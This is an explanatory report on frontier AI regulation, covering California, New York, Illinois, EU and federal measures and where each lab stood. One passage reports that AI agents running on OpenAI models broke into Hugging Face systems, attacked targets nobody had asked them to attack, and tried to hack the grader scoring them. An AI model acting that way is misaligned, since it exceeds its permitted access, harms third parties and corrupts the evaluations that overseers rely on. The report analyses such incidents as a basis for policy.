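# Should frontier AI labs publicly support binding regulation of their own development?

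## What binding rules would require, and where each lab has stood

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier labs, and Microsoft takes part in the same policy debates. Since 2023 these companies have asked governments to regulate them, lobbied against particular bills and helped to write others. Three American states now have laws aimed at them, the European Union has rules in force, and a federal bill is before Congress.

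Binding regulation means legal rules that a lab must follow and that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. A voluntary commitment is a lab's public promise about safety, which no authority can enforce and which the lab can withdraw. The two often have the same content. When California's legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, presented the bill as codifying promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made to test their models and keep safety and security protocols. Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 and the more demanding bill that failed before it.

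### Kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

The rules differ mainly in who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under a disclosure law, the lab decides. The law requires it to publish a safety plan and report incidents, but sets no standard for which models are safe enough. Under independent evaluation, the lab still decides, but an outside body tests or audits the lab and its models.

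Blocking power is legal authority, held by a regulator or a court, to stop a release or have a model withdrawn. Under blocking power alone, a developer can lawfully release a model unless the authority intervenes. Licensing goes further by requiring the authority's approval before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency in May 2023, but none of the measures below would create one.

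This ordering is rough because scope and penalties also matter. An audit that only checks whether a lab followed its own plan may constrain the lab less than a disclosure law with very large fines.

### What "public support" can mean

A lab that says it supports regulation may be doing any of four things, some of which burden it far more than others.

A lab may endorse regulation in principle, which commits it to little because there is no text to hold it to. It may endorse a named bill, which ties it to particular duties and gives legislators something to cite against its competitors. It may propose amendments, in which case outsiders can't judge its support until they know whether the changes would strengthen or weaken the bill. It may also spend money on lobbyists or election committees.

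A company can do several of these at once, and they may conflict. OpenAI expressed support for New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, when the governor signed it in December 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was meanwhile backing Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that announced plans to campaign against Alex Bores, the law's sponsor in the state Assembly. Brockman's money is not OpenAI's and should be reported separately, but the company's statement alone gives an incomplete picture of what its leaders were doing.

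### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer to blocking power than any American frontier AI law now on the books. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and whose training took more than 10^26 operations (an operation is one arithmetical step, so the figure measures computing power). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) set out the duties as they stood that June:

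- Before training, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and build in the ability to shut it down completely.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.
- It could not release the model at all if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.
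- From 2028 it would also need a certificate of compliance from an auditor whom a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, had accredited.

The state's Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, a full shutdown or deletion of the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. The committee insisted that this was not a "state-sponsored licensing regime". That seems right, since no official had to approve a release, although the auditor's certificate would have worked somewhat like a licence from a private body.

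Wiener softened the bill in August 2024. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", but moved the start of annual audits forward to 2026. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without regard to whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

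SB 53, the replacement, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, these developers must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

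SB 53 is a disclosure law that also lets the state fine a lab up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. The lab writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law makes a lab's voluntary commitments enforceable, but only while they remain in the framework.

California legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Labs now send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments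 for models they use only internally. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban, much like the one in SB 1047, on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to pass amendments the next year that would bring it close to California's law. The deal removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

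New York kept some terms stricter than California's. Labs must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they must describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the labs and charge them for the cost. Under the agreed amendments, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois will require the audits that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Besides the familiar duties on transparency and incident reporting, the law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, the Springfield Business Journal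 reported. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

A compliance audit is a limited form of independent evaluation. The auditor checks whether the lab did what the law and its own framework require, but cannot hold back a model. All three state laws therefore fall in the lower half of the ordering. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups them under the same three headings: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

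### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the strongest of the measures in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it lets regulators consider other factors, such as the number of business users. Since August 2025, the makers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and on paper it can block a model by ordering the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

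The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and labs that refuse must prove compliance some other way. Because the Act binds labs whether or not they sign, signing is weaker evidence of support than it may look. The EU has labs give detailed safety plans to the regulator privately, whereas California makes them publish a higher-level version.

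### Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) says the draft covered topics from workforce development to international standards, and that the most important part for developers was its duties for frontier models. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft.

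Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. It would place greater duties on larger developers. The duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments, according to the sponsors' summary as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties listed there do not include government approval before release.

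The bill would also replace differing state standards with uniform national ones. This requires some degree of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The extent of preemption matters a great deal to the bill's allies. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, had reservations about the first draft but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

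Progress has been slow. On 24 August 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee to debate and amend it, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had still not become law in December 2026.

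### Where each lab has stood

The table records what each company said or did about each measure. "Trade association only" means that an industry group took the position but the company did not do so in its own name. The group's position is weak evidence of any single member's view, since a group can oppose a bill that some of its members like.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Musk/xAI |
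|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Sought amendments, then said benefits likely outweighed costs | Opposed | Objected by letter | Objected by letter | No public position found | Musk supported it |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Endorsed | Asked for federal or EU compliance to count instead | Trade association only: oppose unless amended | Called it a positive step | Trade association only: opposed | No public position found |
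| RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025) | Supported | Supported | No public position found | No public position found | No public position found | No public position found |
| SB 315 (Illinois, signed 2026) | Supported | Supported | No public position found | No public position found | No public position found | No public position found |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign | Signed | Signed safety and security chapter only |
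| FRONTIER Act (federal, pending) | Wants mandatory federal rules; no position on this bill found | Wants mandatory federal rules; no position on this bill found | No public position found | No public position found | No public position found | No public position found |

The SB 1047 row is based mostly on letters from the summer of 2024. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August to oppose the bill, arguing that regulation of this kind should be federal. In the same week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote favourably to Newsom about the amended bill but did not endorse it. Musk supported the bill in a post on X, his own social network. His was the clearest support from the head of any frontier lab, which counts against any account in which only Anthropic was in favour.

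A year later, Anthropic was the only frontier lab on the legislature's list of registered supporters of SB 53. In its letter, Anthropic wrote that it would prefer federal rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also contrasted SB 53 with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", so it was endorsing disclosure in preference to something stronger. OpenAI did not register a position, but in August 2025 it had written to Newsom asking that California treat labs as compliant if they had joined the EU Code or a comparable federal arrangement. Two trade groups were on the other side. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, wanted amendments, and the software industry group BSA, whose members include Microsoft, opposed the bill outright.

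By 2026 support for binding rules was no longer limited to one lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill as it went through the General Assembly. Anthropic called itself "the first AI lab to support this bill" in a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the state would be asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. By September both companies were asking Congress for mandatory rules. Anthropic was soon circulating its own federal bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had promised to revise it.

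The weakening of bills partly explains why the labs came to support them. New York's law lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases before OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. But this doesn't explain why both companies supported annual audits in Illinois, a requirement California had been unable to keep in SB 53. Neither company, however, has endorsed a named American bill that contains blocking power. The closest example in the table is their signing of the EU Code, and the EU's powers did not depend on whether they signed. Google, Microsoft and xAI have been mostly silent on American bills since 2025, which could reflect indifference, quiet lobbying or a preference for letting trade associations speak for them.

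### The executive branch in 2026

While Congress deliberated, the White House acted on its own, at first against the states. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. The department announced a task force to bring these challenges in January 2026. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois were still on the books that autumn.

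In June 2026 the administration issued an order creating a government review of frontier models, which labs could join or decline. In this report's terms, the review is independent evaluation based on a voluntary commitment. The same month, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No statute written for frontier AI authorised these restrictions or said what a model must do to avoid them. The federal government had thus constrained particular models more directly than any of the three state laws allows, when Congress had not yet passed even a disclosure law.

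## The case for public support

The argument that frontier labs should publicly support binding regulation rests on five premises:

- AI models can harm people who have no dealings with the company that made them.
- Competition punishes a lab that slows down for safety when its rivals do not.
- A lab can drop a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes costly.
- Labs know things about their models that legislators need in order to write good rules.
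- Decisions of this size belong to democratic bodies.

The case for public support depends mostly on the premise about competition. If that premise were false, a lab worried about the risks could be careful on its own and would have little need of a law.

### Harm to outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents behaving as badly could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

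That forecast comes from the head of a rival company, and the breach doesn't establish it. But Amodei also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The breach does show that one company can run the agents while another bears the consequences.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wants the law to require labs to notify any organisation whose security their models get past during development or evaluation. A law that applied only when a lab released a model would miss such cases.

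### Why a careful lab may want a law

An invented example shows how competition could make a lab want to be regulated. Two labs, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model fully or skip the tests and release it sooner. The numbers are each lab's gain and exclude any harm to the public.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gains 6, B gains 6 | A gains 2, B gains 8 |
| **A skips** | A gains 8, B gains 2 | A gains 3, B gains 3 |

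If B tests, A gains 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If B skips, A gains 3 by skipping and 2 by testing. So A gains more by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both skip and gain 3, although each would have gained 6 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 3 on any lab that skips. Skipping brings 5 instead of 8 if the rival tests, and 0 instead of 3 if the rival skips. Testing still brings 6 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it is now the better choice in both. Both labs test, each gains 6, and neither incurs the penalty. A purely selfish lab would therefore be better off under this law.

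The penalty has to be large enough and likely enough to deter labs from skipping tests. If regulators catch only half of the labs that skip, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5, and a lab whose rival tests again does better by skipping (6.5) than by testing (6). Independent evaluation would help because it makes skipping harder to hide. Existing state laws also seem too weak to deter it. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for SB 53's main duties. Bad publicity and lawsuits may add to that, but the fine alone seems unlikely to outweigh the advantage of releasing first.

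The result also fails if the law doesn't reach B, for example because B is in another country. B still gains more by skipping the tests. A faces the penalty, so it tests and gains 2 while B gains 8, which leaves A worse off than it was with no law. Altman accepted a version of this point in 2023, when he told senators that the United States should go first but that "to be effective we do need something global", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. The same worry underlies Amodei's September essay. He proposed that labs in democratic countries coordinate first, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports to China.

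Some critics, such as Tosin Akintola in Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026), doubt that labs need a law to slow down. Anthropic has since slowed down on its own, at least briefly. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). Amodei, its CEO, called this "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. So a lab can slow down alone, but it loses ground to competitors. A leading lab may have less to lose by slowing down, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

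The example also leaves out any reward for caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers, so other labs adopt the same practices. If such rewards added more than 2 to the gains of a lab that tests, both labs would test without any law. Amodei believes that labs face both this pressure and pressure to cut corners. The best evidence of which is stronger is whether labs kept promises that no one could enforce.

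### What happened to the voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have their models tested before release and to protect the trained parameters, or weights, from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only about 50 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting weights. A company with a low score may have kept its promise and disclosed little about it, which is plausible for security. But outsiders then couldn't verify that it had, which is also a weakness of voluntary commitments.

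In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Most of the large American labs published something in time. xAI published a draft, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version and finished it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

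Anthropic's reversal is stronger evidence because its promise was more demanding. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Despite an unusually strong public commitment to safety, Anthropic reasoned as lab A does in the example.

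The change came a month after SB 53 took effect. The law did not prevent it, since labs may rewrite even the framework that the state enforces. Binding rules would solve this problem only if they set some duties that labs could not revise themselves.

### What labs know, and who should decide

Legislators depend on labs for much of what they know about frontier models. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reported that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Akintola, in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026), cited this as a failure by Anthropic to follow its own advice on outside evaluators. The redactions also meant that any member of Congress who read the public version knew less than METR, which itself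 knew only what Anthropic had let it see.

This is a good reason for labs to share evidence and for laws to require them to, but a weaker reason for labs to design the rules, because the companies with the information also have the most to gain from how legislators use it.

OpenAI has made the democratic argument most explicitly. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Karpf, a critic of the industry, likewise asked whether it should be allowed to police itself.

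Polling suggests that most Americans favor AI safety rules even if they slow development. Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on America's technological rivalry with China. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while nine percent preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup didn't ask who should write the rules or whether they should include blocking power.

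The Pew Research Center's self-funded survey of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This shows public distrust of self-regulation, but 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

### The calls of 2023 and 2024

Lab leaders' early proposals were more ambitious than most of those they have backed since. On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman called it "essential" to develop regulations that encourage safety,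 and argued that independent experts should check his company's work. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Six days later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA To Regulate AI* quoted their proposal that it should be able to inspect systems, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment", which would give it blocking power on an international scale. But they proposed it for "eventually", and OpenAI opposed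 SB 1047 the following year.

Microsoft published a plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, in the same month. It proposed that a new agency license the most capable models and that the data centres running them also be licensed. The data centre requirement would have put duties on Microsoft's own cloud business, although a licensing system could also have favoured companies large enough to meet its terms.

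Musk had been asking for regulation longer than any of them. He called for some regulatory oversight of AI in 2014, and in 2017 he told American governors to regulate it before a disaster happened. When he backed SB 1047 in August 2024, he called it "a tough call" and compared AI with other products and technologies that could endanger the public. So his argument was about product safety and didn't depend on a race between labs. By then he also owned xAI, which the bill would probably have covered.

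Support also came from inside companies that objected to the bill. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help attackers disable critical infrastructure. The signatories had seen the technology up close, and those still employed had some reason to keep quiet. But they were a small, self-selected part of the workforce.

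### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic's position changed the most. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) used the competition argument only to support disclosure, writing that without a law, labs might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why he no longer thought disclosure was enough. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had since made the cybersecurity risks clear, and that biological risks might soon follow.

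Anthropic's CEO based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most capable AI models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's ideas went "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

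The accompanying framework is more tentative. Anthropic (2026) proposed firm duties for labs that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Within six months of the law's passage, these labs would have to hire an independent evaluator, which would publish its own review of their risk reports. But Anthropic listed several options for the agency's power to block, and suggested that legislators might start with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency could act only after specified failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Under another, it would have to go to court. Such limits would protect labs from arbitrary decisions, but an agency that could not act on its own assessment would depend heavily on the evaluators.

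Amodei's November essay extended the proposal and set out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. The extended proposal would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as public releases. Akintola objected that Amodei had not defined the "unacceptable risk" that would justify this. Amodei also wanted federal law to act mainly as a floor, leaving states "free to go further in most areas". Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's essay offered principles rather than the text of a bill, and one critic judged the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated that autumn to be weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

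OpenAI's June blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, "not [...] approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. In the two-lab example, OpenAI's plan would make it harder for a lab to skip the tests, but a lab could still profit by releasing a model that did badly on them. The main deterrent would be that the lab had to publish the findings and its response.

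By September OpenAI's tone was more urgent. Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and another on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not ask for an authority with power to block a release. He listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, although the company had not registered a position on it before it passed.

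Google DeepMind has been less specific about American law. In July its head, Demis Hassabis, published a paper that Lehane (2026) welcomed in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as a contribution to the debate on international standards. Altman had just proposed an American-led forum to set such standards, which would give countries and companies access to the technology if they followed the rules. Akintola reported that Hassabis, Altman and Musk all publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay, but their support was in principle and did not commit them to a particular bill.

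Lab employees had by then gone further in public than their employers. More than 1,200 people signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which circulated in the summer of 2026 and gave Amodei's essay its name. One signer, the policy analyst Dean Ball, said that most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still "much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). The number of signatures is good evidence that many people close to the work worry about its pace. It is weaker evidence that they support any given law, since people who agree that development is too fast can still disagree about what a regulator should do.

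### Why support has to be public

A lab can obey good rules without campaigning for them, as most companies do with fire codes, but only once those rules exist. While legislators are writing them, they hear mostly from those who choose to comment, and trade associations objected to both SB 53 and the Illinois bill. A lab that publicly accepts a duty makes it harder for others to argue that no company could meet it, as Anthropic did when it wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and several competitors already followed. Private assurances are less useful, because legislators can't cite them and nobody can hold the lab to them later.

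It is hard to tell how much difference a lab's public support makes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite Musk's support and signed SB 53 after Anthropic endorsed it, but SB 53 was also a much weaker bill. An endorsement probably matters most when a bill would create a new duty and other labs are fighting it, which is also when a lab has the most reason to stay silent.

A lab that supports a rule gives up some freedom to change its mind and invites suspicion, in addition to accepting audits and slower releases. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping the rules to serve itself). The first lab to back a bill faces this criticism whether or not the bill passes. By the logic of the two-lab example, it benefits only if the bill becomes law and binds its rivals too.

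## The case against supporting these rules

Companies that fought SB 1047 argued that California was the wrong government to regulate frontier AI, that nobody yet knew how to test for the dangers, that the bill should have regulated the uses of models rather than the models themselves, or that it would help China. Few of them said that frontier AI should go unregulated. Some of their objections apply to any binding rule, but a lab that objects only to a particular bill can ask for a better one.

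### The wrong level of government

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter of 21 August that it opposed SB 1047. The bill dealt with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, mainly objected that federal bodies such as the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies understand those threats best. He argued that the public would be less safe if states competed with Washington for the same few specialists. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. He thought states should keep to narrower subjects, such as deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centres and power plants.

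Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This was nearly true. Kwon objected to putting the Attorney General and a state board in charge of enforcement, but not to the tests themselves.

Wiener agreed that the issue "should be handled at the federal level," as he told Bloomberg TV that week, according to Fortune (2024), but he didn't expect Congress to act. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, he wrote that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". He added that companies had threatened to leave over California's privacy law but had stayed. SB 1047 would in any case have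 applied to every developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters.

Lofgren gave a more worrying example in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, noting that Meta had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of European rules. A company can stay in California and still withhold a product there, although it would give up a very large market.

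Wiener has so far been right about Congress. More than two years later, it still has not passed a frontier AI law. Kwon's letter named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would have backed the new US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. None would have put a binding safety duty on a lab. A company that insisted on federal rules in August 2024 was in practice choosing no binding rules for some time.

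OpenAI went further in March 2025, when it suggested to the White House that companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government should get relief from state rules, Insurance Journal reported. Lehane said that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". Under this plan, a lab could have escaped binding state law by making a voluntary commitment. Kwon's argument about expertise supports a binding federal law instead of state bills, but it doesn't support replacing state law with voluntary commitments.

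### The wrong time

If legislators write rules before anyone understands a risk, they may require the wrong tests, and labs will assign scarce safety staff to passing them. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, told Wiener in June 2024 that his bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill called for. A coalition led by CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, wanted the state to wait until the US AI Safety Institute had finished its work. Amodei similarly said on a podcast that June that the industry should first reach consensus on responsible scaling policies, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

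Wiener answered that the bill referred to federal guidance and industry best practice so that its requirements could change as the science did. The federal standards institute had already published a detailed draft. He told Lofgren that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never pass anything. The lab employees who supported the bill also disagreed with Sherman, calling it "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test whether their models could cause severe harm, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

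SB 1047 divided the three scientists who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it.

Bengio, Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) admitted in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain". They still thought the risks likely and serious enough to justify testing, and saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years. They relied mostly on their own expertise and on the trend towards AI agents that act without human direction. Wiener gave Lofgren more specific evidence, quoting an expert who had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and thought such tools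 had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year.

LeCun considered such fears premature, according to VentureBeat. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's Brain research team, wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that nobody knew how to build a model that others couldn't adapt for harm. Users could get past a model's safeguards with cleverly written prompts, and anyone with an open model's weights could remove them with a little more training. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li complained in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, set an arbitrary size threshold and would cripple academic research.

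Much of this disagreement was over what to do with evidence that both sides accepted. Ng's point about safeguards is a good reason not to blame a developer for every misuse of its model, but also to test a model before releasing its weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this, but it could not take the model back.

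Several of these scientists had ties to one side, though that doesn't show who was right. LeCun worked for Meta. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's article.

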